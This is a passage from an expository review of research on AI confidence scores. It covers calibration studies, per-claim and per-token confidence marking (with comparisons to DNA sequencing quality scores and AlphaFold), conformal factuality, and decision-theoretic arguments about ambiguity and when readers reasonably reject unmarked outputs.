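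Neither experiment had a group that saw answers without confidence scores, so the results show that calibrated scores were better than biased ones, but not that they were better than no scores. Li and colleagues also called a system calibrated if its average confidence matched its accuracy, which can be true even if its right answers don't get higher scores than its wrong ones.

Calibration mattered much less in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025). In one task, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Recalibrating the model hardly changed how closely people's ratings followed its predictions. But the original scores had an expected calibration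 error of just 0.09 for rain and 0.06 for loans, so recalibration could correct them by only a few percentage points on average.

According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge risks, people tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. To offset this, Nizri and colleagues raised the high calibrated figures and lowered the low ones before displaying them. Their formula turns 80 percent into about 94 and 20 percent into about 13. In both tasks, people's choices then followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibration alone, but their ratings of trust did not change.

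Closer agreement with predictions is a form of reliance, the first of the two outcomes. The rain task had no right answer about when to cancel, because nobody specified how bad a wet picnic or a needless cancellation would be. The loan task paid participants for good decisions, but the paper compares the methods by how closely people followed the model, not by how well they did. The adjustment made people respond more to the numbers, but it remains open whether they decided better.

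Experts can have good reason to ignore confidence scores. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament with 16 AI systems. On one type of question, each team gave its own answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two systems before giving a final answer. Teams' accuracy rose from 43 percent to 82 percent. Choosing between the two systems' answers at random would have been right 59 percent of the time.

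Very little of this improvement came from the confidence scores. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave for revising an answer. Agreement with an AI system accounted for 55 percent of revisions, the players' own knowledge for 35 percent and confidence scores for 2 percent. When teams followed a confidence score, they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when they followed their own knowledge. Confidence did not strongly predict whether a team switched to a system's answer.

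In one game, a team was asked which element lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI system answered carbon with 93 percent confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87 percent. Different people had built the systems, and nothing ensured that their confidence scores were comparable. The team would have been wrong if it had chosen the answer with the higher score, but it had already guessed nitrogen and kept that answer.

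The players learned which systems to trust by watching them play. When the two systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27 percent of the time early on and 75 percent by the end. On another type of question, a system could answer for the team, and the team could silence it for the rest of the game. The system's recent accuracy best predicted what the team would do. Gor and colleagues only observed these choices, so they cannot show how players would have treated scores that were comparable across systems.

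The players' other main guide was agreement, which could also mislead them. When one system repeated a team's wrong guess and the other gave the right answer, the team failed to adopt it almost two thirds of the time.

### Learning to correct the numbers

If people can learn from experience how to read a biased score, calibration matters less. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the system was right and immediately found out if they were correct. The colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

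The system was right half the time, but its confidence was related to its accuracy differently in each of four groups. In the standard version, confidence centred on about 73 percent for right answers and 27 percent for wrong ones. In the overconfident version, the centres were about 88 and 50 percent, so an answer at 60 percent was probably wrong. The underconfident version lowered both centres instead. The reversed version gave wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

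| System's confidence | Judgements right, trials 1–10 | Judgements right, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

After 40 trials, participants did as well with a consistently overconfident or underconfident system as with the standard one. They had much more difficulty when the system's confidence was reversed. In the last 20 trials, 44 percent of that group still judged no more than 60 percent of answers correctly, compared with less than 15 percent of each of the other groups.

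The researchers describe what people learned with an equation. If c is the stated confidence and v is the participant's own estimate that the answer is right, then

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c/(1 − c))

The person's general trust in the system is b, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in confidence. Someone who takes every score at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. After each trial, the model adjusts b and w in proportion to the error, which is the difference between v and the actual result.

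At first, participants trusted the system too much and responded too little to its confidence, treating a stated 50 percent as about 65. In the overconfident group, b (baseline trust) then fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w (the weight given to stated confidence) rose from about half to nearly 3. With these changes, a typical participant's estimate of the chance that an answer marked 60 percent was right fell from about 70 percent to about 32 percent. In the reversed group, participants needed a negative w to judge answers correctly. Those who failed to learn this ended with w near zero, so they no longer took high confidence as a sign that an answer was right, but had not learned to take it as a sign that the answer was wrong.

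This setting was very favourable for learning, because Li and Steyvers had separated the scores for right and wrong answers so widely that an ideal observer could have judged 97 percent of the answers correctly. The corresponding AUROC is above 0.99, whereas the six models in Sánchez's harder document test ranged from 0.57 to 0.85. If the scores had kept the same bell-shaped spread but overlapped enough to give an AUROC of 0.75, even an ideal observer would have judged only about 68 percent correctly. The lesson would also have been harder to learn, because many more trials would have seemed to contradict it.

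Participants also got feedback after every answer, whereas a chatbot user may find out days later, or never, that a claim was false. Li and Steyvers acknowledge that learning would probably be harder with late or missing feedback, and that they did not test whether the learning lasts or carries over to other tasks. In real use, the right correction may also change from one task to the next, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol between charts and documents. And if a system gives nearly every answer the same high confidence, a user has few differences to learn from.

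Users will therefore probably adapt to consistently overstated confidence if they use a system often and soon see the results. It would be unwise to rely on this for occasional users or for questions whose answers nobody checks.

### Whether calibration is the right target

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, question developers' usual aim of producing calibrated scores. They used records of people working with AI advice to predict how people would respond to confidence scores, then looked for the scores that would lead to the best final decisions. These were more extreme than the calibrated scores. According to Nizri and colleagues, making a system look more confident than it was improved the accuracy of people's final decisions and their confidence in them across several tasks.

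Overstated confidence can improve decisions when people give advice too little weight. Suppose a system is rightly 70 percent confident in a claim, having already taken into account everything the user knows. The user starts at 40 percent and averages the two figures, reaching 55 percent. If using a true claim gains 1 and using a false one loses 2, the user needs to be more than two-thirds confident to use the claim, and so rejects it. If the system displays 95 percent instead, the user reaches 67.5 percent and uses the claim, for an average gain of 0.1.

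Exaggerating confidence helps only users who discount the score by about the expected amount. Someone with more to lose who takes 95 percent at face value will use a claim they should have rejected. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people gained less from the overconfident system than from the calibrated one, which shows that exaggeration can do harm in practice. The two results are compatible if people gave the advice too little weight in the setting where exaggeration helped, and enough or too much weight in the setting where it did harm.

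The benefit may also wear off. Participants in the dots experiment learned within 50 trials to discount an overconfident system, and once users do, the developer would have to exaggerate further to get the same effect. Li and colleagues also object on ethical grounds that anyone who adjusts confidence to steer users could steer them towards choices that harm them.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even a rational user may be unable to make good use of calibrated confidence scores, because the user has knowledge that the scores don't reflect. The best policy can be to trust some low-confidence answers more than high-confidence ones, and a user is unlikely to discover this.

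In an invented case, a system marks 100 claims "40 percent" and another 100 "60 percent", and both marks are calibrated. The user also has an opinion about each claim.

| | Marked 40% | Marked 60% |
|---|---|---|
| User inclined to believe the claim | 40 of 50 true | 30 of 50 true |
| User inclined to doubt it | 0 of 50 true | 30 of 50 true |

This could happen if the claims marked 40 percent depended on a fact that the user could see and the system could not. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, the only claims worth using are those that the system marks 40 percent and the user believes. A user who uses only those claims gains 20. A user who never trusts a lower mark more than a higher one can gain at most 10, by ignoring the marks and using every claim they believe. Using only the claims that the user believes and that have the higher mark loses 10, though it seems prudent.

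Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose fixing this by calibrating scores separately for different levels of the user's own confidence. In the example, the system would mark claims the user believes as either 80 or 60 percent, and claims the user doubts as either 0 or 60 percent. A higher mark would then always be a better reason to use a claim, and the user could gain the full 20 with an ordinary threshold. Their experiments with human decision-makers on four tasks suggest that scores with this property can lead to better decisions.

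Blackwell's theorem still applies to someone who knows every figure in the table, so the result does not show that calibrated scores are worse than none. The difficulty is in learning those figures. The proof also does not show how often such cases arise. The problem in the census task was different, because people had little information that the model lacked.

The remedy also requires users to give their opinion before the system states its confidence, and developers to have records of how often similar users were right. That is feasible for a hospital that already asks its doctors for a diagnosis before showing them the computer's, but much harder for a chatbot, whose users often ask a question because they have no opinion yet.

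Both criticisms concern what to display to a particular reader, and a developer still needs an accurate estimate to start from. Nizri and colleagues' method first calibrates the model, then adjusts the figures for human readers. Because the steps are separate, a developer can keep the calibrated figure on record for others to check, and can omit the adjustment for users who apply a threshold by calculation.

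## Marking confidence on the separate parts of an output

Most of the experiments on decisions attached a score to one short answer, such as the name of a city. A chatbot's reply often runs to several paragraphs, and a single score for all of it cannot show which parts are weak. In the opening set of ten claims, five are at 75 percent and five at 25, so the average is 50 percent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 4,300. Neither figure helps the user find the five claims worth using.

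Programmers in a study by Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, raised this objection to a design that gave a whole block of AI-written code a single score. Many said the score would not help them find errors. One said a low score would make them "just trash the entire thing" and write the code themselves.

### Two fields that mark every part

A DNA sequencing machine produces reads, which are strings of the letters A, C, G and T that stand for the four bases of DNA. For each letter, software records a quality score

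Q = −10 log₁₀ P

where P is the probability that the letter is wrong. As *Sequencing DNA with nanopores* explains, Q10 means an error rate of 1 in 10 and Q20 means 1 in 100. Q30 means 1 in 1,000. Biologists call these Phred scores. Ewing and colleagues, who did the influential early work on them, predicted the score of each base from a lookup table arranged by four features. *Estimating Phred scores of Illumina base calls by logistic regression* replaces the table with a fitted formula for the probability that a base is right.

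According to *ParticleCall*, other programs can then use the scores to discard doubtful reads or to shorten a read where the scores of individual bases fall too low. They can also use the scores later, when they join reads into longer sequences or look for places where one person's DNA differs from another's. *CHOPER Filters Enable Rare Mutation Detection in Complex Mutagenesis Populations* looked for rare mutations, which a misread base can resemble, so in one test it replaced every base scored below Q30 with "N", for "any base".

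Suppose a sequencing read has 150 letters, the first 140 at Q40 (1 error in 10,000) and the last ten at Q10 (1 error in 10). The chance that the whole read is correct is only 34 percent. Given only that figure, a program could either keep or discard the whole read. With a score for each letter, it can cut off the last ten and keep 140 letters that have a 99 percent chance of all being correct.

The formula doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. Nanopore machines, a newer type of sequencer, also report quality on the Phred scale, but *Sequencing DNA with nanopores* warns that their scores may differ from true Phred values. Researchers can check the scores by aligning reads with a reference sequence and counting the differences.

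AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids, called residues. *Fold or flop* describes how it scores each residue. Its developers trained part of the network on experimental structures to predict how well the distances between atoms would match the measured ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, a score of at least 90 counts as very high, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low, and below 50 as very low. The public database, which holds more than 200 million predicted structures, gives each band its own colour. The score is an estimate of accuracy, not a probability, so 90 does not mean that a residue has a 90 percent chance of being right.

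Later comparisons with experiments were mostly favourable. *AlphaFold two years on* reports a test on 215 protein structures that researchers had worked out by a harder experimental method, probably because the usual shortcut had failed. The shortcut needs a starting model that closely resembles the real protein. With AlphaFold's predictions as starting models, the shortcut worked for 208 of the 215.

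*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* compared predictions with 102 high-quality experimental maps of where a protein's electrons are. The researchers made the maps without using the published structures, so a predicted feature that conflicts with both the map and the published structure is probably wrong. They concluded, in the paper's full title, that predictions "accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination".

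Even a prediction that scores above 90 can be wrong, because the score measures only local accuracy. The prediction can give two sections of a protein the right shapes but place them at the wrong angle to each other. A user who wants to know how the sections fit together needs a different measure.

The score can also be too low. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* found 551 predictions of human proteins with a long, low-scoring stretch that still looked like a normal protein. Some of these stretches were mostly correct, but only 35 of the 551 predictions had an experimental structure that covered much of the low-scoring part. Proteins that are easy to study in the laboratory tend to get high confidence scores from AlphaFold, so researchers have the fewest experimental results for checking low scores.

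Marking confidence on every part became routine in sequencing and AlphaFold partly because everyone agrees on what a base or a residue is, and experiments can show whether the output is correct. Researchers had many such results to fit the scores to and test them against. Software can also apply a threshold to thousands of scores, which would be tedious to do by hand. These conditions are all harder to meet for written text.

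### Splitting a text into claims

Before marking confidence on the parts of a text, one has to decide what the parts are. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) have GPT-4 break its own answer into small, independent claims. A sentence about Abraham Lincoln, for instance, yields separate claims about his birthplace, his job and what made him famous. Mohri and Hashimoto note that there is no agreed way to divide a text into claims. If a program treats a person's date and place of birth as one claim, an error in the date makes the whole claim false, even if the place is right and would have been usable as a separate claim.

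The next step is to estimate confidence in each claim. Mohri and Hashimoto tried asking GPT-4 to state its confidence as a number. They also had it answer the same request five more times and counted how many of the new answers supported each claim. This second method adapts repeated questioning to long answers, but it still misses errors that a model makes every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement between repeated answers to short trivia questions. One model repeated four of its nine errors in all three extra answers, and another repeated two of its eight.

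A system can then display the confidence, reword the doubtful claims or remove them. Reworded text is easier to read than a page of percentages. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2024 method that trains models to express uncertainty in long answers. But readers interpret hedging words differently, and a text with a hedge in every sentence gives them many chances to misread one.

Meyer and colleagues point to two methods from 2025 that make a model mark its confidence in separate parts of its output as it writes. LoVeC uses reinforcement learning to train a model to add a confidence score to each statement in a long answer, and MMBoundary attaches confidence to individual steps of reasoning. In their own test, Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash, without extra training, for five claims about each of 20 people and its confidence in each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia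 without seeing the stated confidence.

Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five, and did not settle the other 12. Average confidence was 92 percent for the supported claims and 83 percent for the false ones. The scores ranked the claims well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but this figure is rough because only five claims were false. The false claims also scored high enough to mislead a user. Someone who gains 1 from accepting a true claim and loses 2 from accepting a false one would accept a claim marked 83 percent.

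Checking the claims was also a problem. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 20 claims as contradicting Wikipedia, but the researchers reviewed those 20 by hand and changed the label on 15. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many errors in labels from paid online workers in earlier studies that they labelled all their own data themselves. Developers need many checked claims to calibrate claim-level scores, and both cheap ways of getting them, using a model or paying online workers, seem unreliable.

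Scores near a cutoff are also unstable. On the trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues asked again for confidence in the same answers, rewording the request without changing its meaning. Between 4 and 9 percent of answers moved across a cutoff of 80 percent. If a system removes every claim below a cutoff, some claims will stay or go because of how a developer worded the request.

### Deleting claims until an error rate holds

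Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, handles poorly calibrated scores by using checked examples to choose the cutoff below which claims are removed. The cutoff is meant to leave only true claims in a stated share of outputs, such as 80 percent.

Suppose a developer has nine outputs and has checked every claim in them. For each output, the developer finds the safe cutoff, which is the lowest one at which all remaining claims are true and stay true at any higher cutoff. The developer then lists the nine safe cutoffs from lowest to highest. For a target of 80 percent, the method uses the eighth. With n checked outputs and an allowed error rate α, the general rule is to take number

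(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The rule works because, if a new output comes from the same source as the nine, its safe cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among theirs. In eight of those positions, its cutoff is no higher than the eighth on the list, so everything left after deletion is true. Stricter targets require more checked outputs. A 95 percent target, for example, requires at least 19.

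The argument holds even if the scores are poor. With random scores, the outputs would still meet the target, but the method would have to delete far more text than it would with better scores.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 requests of each of three types. The figures below are for scores based on agreement among repeated answers, and they are approximate because they come from the paper's graphs.

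| Type of request | Outputs with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Questions typed into Google | 75% | 90% | a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

The method removed about half the claims from most biographies, rather than emptying the difficult ones and leaving the easy ones intact. It cut a description of the Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore from a paragraph on his politics and his work as a historian to two sentences, which gave his birth and death years and said that he was a political activist from Bessarabia. In an answer to a mathematics problem, GPT-4 had simplified three terms, one of them incorrectly, and added them up. The method removed the wrong step and the total, which left the user with one term to work out.

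For many users, such deletion does more harm than good. Suppose a developer applies an 80 percent target to many sets like the ten claims. If the system keeps only the stronger five, all of them are true in 24 percent of sets. The system can reach the target only by deleting everything, which works because the method counts an empty output as correct. But the user who gains 1 from a true claim and loses 2 from a false one would have gained 1.25 per set from those five claims. Conformal factuality suits tasks where one false claim spoils the rest, as it might in a proof, but it doesn't suit someone who wants a list of leads.

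A weaker target requires only a certain share of the remaining claims to be true. If that share is 60 percent, the stronger five claims meet it in about 90 percent of sets, so the system could keep them all. Mohri and Hashimoto tried shares of 70 to 90 percent, which reduced the number of deletions, but they describe the gains as small. Whatever the target, deletion imposes one cutoff on users with different action thresholds, as the flag in the four-claim example did.

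The guarantee holds only on average over requests like the checked ones, so a system could meet its target overall while doing much worse on one subject. If users start to ask different kinds of questions, the guarantee may fail altogether. The cutoff depends on which outputs the developer happened to check. When Mohri and Hashimoto split their 50 examples in half at random many times, using one half to set the cutoff and the other to test it, the share of fully correct outputs had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

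The method also has difficulty when claims depend on each other. It treats an output as correct if each remaining claim is correct, which is reasonable for a biography. But in a chain of reasoning, deleting one step can leave the next unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore extends the method so that the claims it keeps are coherent as well as true.

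### Marks on words and on steps

Displaying the scores avoids deletion, but its usefulness depends on how readers use them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of marking the same answers. Their 192 participants were Americans with a university degree and no medical job. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of written answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. Participants could open the AI system's links or search the web before deciding.

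A quarter of the participants saw no marking, and another quarter saw a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer. The next group saw the answer as a diagram linking a central claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the text with each word shaded red according to how uncertain it was. They could point at a word to see its exact score, and set a threshold so that only the more uncertain words stood out.

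| | No marking | One score | Score for each step | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI answer | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Said they relied on the AI answer | 68% | 65% | 74% | 64% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Final answers right | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Shading the words made people more likely to agree with the AI system, whether or not it was right. Compared with no marking, agreement rose from 83 to 89 percent for right answers and from 52 to 57 percent for wrong ones. A table in the paper shows a larger rise for the wrong answers. Because half of the AI answers were wrong, the extra agreement did not help participants overall.

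Participants who saw scores for each step agreed with the AI system no more often than those without marking, but they checked less. They clicked a link on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent among those without marking, and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 34 percent. One person said there was no need to check because the AI tool had summarised all the key information.

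Less checking is not necessarily bad, since good marks should let users skip checks that aren't worth the effort. There is some sign of this here. Participants with step scores searched the web on 34 percent of questions when the AI answer was wrong and 16 percent when it was right, while the groups with shaded words or no marking showed no significant difference. But skipping checks didn't save participants a significant amount of time, and the checks they made didn't lead to more right answers. The questions may have been too hard. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

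These results do not isolate the effect of marking smaller parts, because the word scores came from token probabilities, the other scores came from asking the model, and each type of score had its own display. Villavicencio and colleagues chose these differences on purpose, because real systems would differ in the same ways. They also left the scores uncalibrated, so the study shows how people respond to marks that current systems can easily produce. They note that better-calibrated scores could lead to different behaviour.

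### What a doubtful word means

Token probabilities are a convenient source of confidence marks because a model computes them anyway, but they also reflect the choice of wording. Suppose a model always gives the right birthplace for someone, but is equally likely to introduce it with "born in", "a native of" or "from". The first word of whichever phrase it writes has a probability of 33 percent, so the display that Villavicencio and colleagues used would give that word an uncertainty of 67 percent. The same display would not shade a false date that the model writes every time.

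Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether marks work better when they track errors than when they track the model's token probabilities. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, completed three short programming tasks, making some mistakes in each. Nine programmers then corrected the code, six for each task. The researchers highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. For comparison, they made a second version in which they highlighted about the same amount of text, but chose the tokens with the lowest probabilities.

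The low-probability highlights often fell on correct code. Many marked the start of a new section or a newly named variable, where the model could have continued in several acceptable ways. In one task, they did not mark obvious errors such as a command from another programming language. Thirty other programmers then had ten minutes to do each task, with one of the two sets of highlights or with none.

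| | No highlights | Low token probability | Likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The low-probability highlights gave no measurable benefit over plain code. Programmers worked significantly faster with the correction-based highlights than with the low-probability ones, and added fewer characters than they did without highlights. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, though they look large. Programmers rated even the correction-based highlights about neutral, and some complained that a highlight did not show them what to change.

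This was a best case for the method, because the researchers had already watched people correct the same code they used in the test. A real product would have to predict the corrections for new code. It could learn from its users' edits, but it would then never learn to mark errors that most users overlook.

Highlights based on the model's own uncertainty worked better in a study of translation. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights. Others saw highlights produced by a program trained on errors that people had marked, highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, or highlights on passages that at least two of three other professionals had changed. In total, 42 translators took part, including those who prepared the highlights and judged the results.

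Highlights based on the model's own uncertainty matched the translators' edits about as well as those from the trained program. One possible reason is how the researchers measured uncertainty. They ran the model ten times with random parts of it switched off and looked at how much each word's probability varied. A word that is one of several good choices may have a low but steady probability, so it would not count as uncertain by this measure. Translation also leaves less freedom than an open question, because the original text determines what the translator has to say.

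Still, the benefits were modest. No type of highlight made translators consistently faster, and speed depended more on the individual translator than on the highlights. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as a reversed number or a missing "not", and translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of them. Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, which conflicts with this result. Several found the highlights distracting. Even among the translators whose highlights were based on other professionals' changes, only one came to like them.

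Translators into Italian who saw highlights changed more than twice as much text as those who didn't, while translators into Dutch who saw them changed about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suspect that culture plays a part. With only three translators for each type of highlight in each language, personal habits could also explain much of the difference between the languages.

### What readers make of the unmarked text

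A highlight also changes how people read the text around it. In the code experiment, several programmers assumed that code without a highlight was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." This may be why shaded words made people agree with the AI system more often in the medical experiment. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassured people.

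The more errors the system marks, the more this reassurance is justified. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, four of them false, and the system highlights five. If those five include three of the false claims, 14 of the 15 unmarked claims are true, and a reader can reasonably raise their confidence in the unmarked claims from 80 to 93 percent. If the highlights are no better than random, they will include one false claim on average, and the unmarked claims will be no more reliable than before, but the reader cannot tell this from the page.

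A highlight also can't mark something that is missing. In one programming task, Codex added an unwanted "0" and failed to handle a special case. The highlights based on corrections marked the "0", and deleting it was enough to pass the automatic tests. Three of the nine programmers who saw these highlights submitted code that still failed on the special case. Similar shares of the other groups did too, so the highlights may not have caused the oversight. But those three finished in 6.8 minutes on average, while programmers who made the same mistake took 7.5 minutes without highlights and 9.1 with the low-probability highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting notes in the margin where something may be missing.

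A developer could reduce the false reassurance by stating how often unmarked claims are wrong. Measuring that rate requires checked examples, as calibration does. Planting errors, as in the translation study, is a simple way to get some, because the researchers know where each error is. Highlights based on the model's own uncertainty covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, while the other types of highlight missed some. A few translators noticed that the highlights missed errors, so they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence.

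## Why a reader may reasonably reject a whole output when guesses are unmarked

The translators who distrusted the highlights checked every sentence. A reader without time for that may reject the whole output, and this is sometimes reasonable. If a reader knows that half the claims are true, but needs a two-thirds chance that a claim is true before acting on it, no unmarked claim is reliable enough to act on. Someone reading an unfamiliar chatbot's answer usually doesn't know even this proportion, so they can't tell whether the answer contains one guess or is mostly guesswork.

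Suppose the answer has ten claims, each either 75 or 25 percent likely to be true, and the reader doesn't know how many there are of each kind. The average reliability could be anywhere from 25 percent, if all ten are guesses, to 75 percent, if none are. Economists call this ambiguity, which means not knowing the probability, rather than knowing that it is, for example, 50 percent.

### Not knowing how much is guesswork

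In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in an unknown ratio. A player draws a ball and wins $100 if it has the colour they bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture whichever colour they must bet on. No set of probabilities fits these choices. Preferring the known urn when betting on red implies that red has less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it when betting on black implies the same of black, but the two chances must add up to 100 percent.

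Ellsberg gathered these answers informally, and a small minority preferred the unknown urn. Later researchers have studied the common preference for the known urn at length, and Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, call it ubiquitous. Many of the people Ellsberg asked still preferred the known urn when it had 49 red balls and they had to bet on red, so they weren't just breaking a tie.

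Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 1989, turned this caution into an exact rule. The decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities that all seem possible, works out the expected value of an action under each, and judges the action by the lowest. For a reader who gains 1 from a true claim and loses L from a false one, and who thinks the reliability r lies somewhere in a range, the value of using a claim is

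lowest value of r − (1 − r)L over the range

With L = 0.8, the action threshold is about 44 percent. A claim from a source known to be right half the time is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1, so the reader should use it. If the reliability may be anything from 25 to 75 percent, the claim is worth between −0.35 and +0.55. Under the rule, only the lower value counts, so the reader refuses every claim. Marking each claim's reliability would solve this even if the reader never learned how many guesses there were, because the reader could use the claims marked 75 percent, each worth 0.55, and discard those marked 25 percent.

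A Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to everything uncertain, including a source's reliability, would object that the reader should average over the possibilities. If every reliability between 25 and 75 percent is equally likely, a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true and is worth 0.1, the same as if the reader had known the reliability was 50 percent. Ellsberg imagined an exasperated critic asking why anyone would count the bad possibilities twice, when the best estimate already gives them their proper weight. His cautious decision-maker answers that the estimate rests on very little information. It would be good enough for a bet of pennies, but when the stakes are high it makes sense to ask how much one could reasonably expect to lose.

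The reply has some force here because the average depends on weights that the reader can't defend. If a claim is equally likely to come from a source that is right 75 percent of the time or one that is right 25 percent of the time, it is worth +0.1. If the bad source is twice as likely as the good one, the claim is worth −0.05. The decision depends on which weights the reader uses, and someone who has never used the system has no good grounds for choosing between them.

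Ambiguity about a source's reliability also concentrates risk, which matters even to a Bayesian who dislikes large losses. Suppose the reader uses 100 independent claims from a source known to be right half the time. The average total is 10, and the chance of ending with a loss is about 14 percent, because good and bad luck on individual claims mostly cancel out. If the source is equally likely to be right 25 or 75 percent of the time, the average total is still 10, but the chance of a loss is about 50 percent, and losses are typically around 35. Using more claims doesn't help, since they all share the same unknown reliability.

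One drawback of the worst-case rule is that it can violate what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. Ellsberg describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Making yellow a winning colour changes both bets in the same way, so under the principle it should not reverse the preference. The worst-case rule reverses it because red has a known one-third chance of winning and "black or yellow" a known two-thirds chance, while the chances for the other two bets could be much lower. Ellsberg found that several people who had accepted the principle, including Savage, kept their choices after thinking them over. This shows the choices weren't careless, though it doesn't prove them right.

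The rule also doesn't specify how wide the range should be, and the reader's decision depends on that width. If the range is 45 to 55 percent, each claim is worth at least 0.01 and the reader accepts them, but if it is 40 to 60 percent, the lowest value is −0.08 and the reader refuses. A reader who considers every reliability from 0 to 100 percent possible will refuse anything that could do harm.

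Ellsberg preferred a compromise that gives weight ρ to the best estimate and 1 − ρ to the worst case, where ρ is the decision-maker's confidence in the estimate. For the reader with L = 0.8 this gives

0.1ρ − 0.35(1 − ρ)

which is positive only if ρ is above about 78 percent. So a reader can refuse without ignoring the best estimate, and will stop refusing after enough experience with the system. Ellsberg notes that such a rule favours familiar methods over new ones, even when the familiar ones carry a high known risk. A reader who follows it may go on using a poor reference book because its faults are well known.

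*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper on the same models, defines a choice as objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set, and as subjectively rational if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. When the value of using the claims ranges from −0.35 to +0.55, neither using nor refusing them is objectively rational, because each does better under some reliabilities. Refusing them is subjectively rational. The reader may therefore reasonably reject the output because of the ambiguity, but nobody can show from the same information that a more trusting reader has made a mistake.

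### Judging a source by one error

Readers of a source soon notice a false claim and have to decide what it implies about the rest. Two readers who start with the same expectation of the source can reasonably reach very different conclusions.

The beta distribution is a common way to model this. It represents a person's belief about an unknown success rate with two numbers, a and b. The expected rate is a/(a + b). Each true claim adds 1 to a, and each false one adds 1 to b. Suppose two readers both expect 80 percent of a system's claims to be true. The first has a = 8 and b = 2, as if they had already checked ten claims. The second has a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, as if they had checked only one. The second reader thinks the system is probably either very good or very bad.

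| Claims checked | Sure reader expects | Unsure reader expects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One, true | 82% | 90% |
| One, false | 73% | 40% |
| Nine true, one false | 85% | 89% |

After one false claim, the sure reader's estimate that another claim is true drops to 8/11, or 73 percent, and the unsure reader's drops to 0.8/2, or 40 percent. If both need at least a two-thirds chance that a claim is true before using it, the sure reader keeps using the output, while the unsure reader rejects the rest of it. That rejection is reasonable given how little the unsure reader knew. People are likely to be in that position with a new model, or with a familiar one on a subject they have never asked it about.

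In the last row, one of ten checked claims is wrong, and both readers should still be more trusting than they were before the check. A reader who remembers the error and forgets the nine correct claims will reject more than is reasonable.

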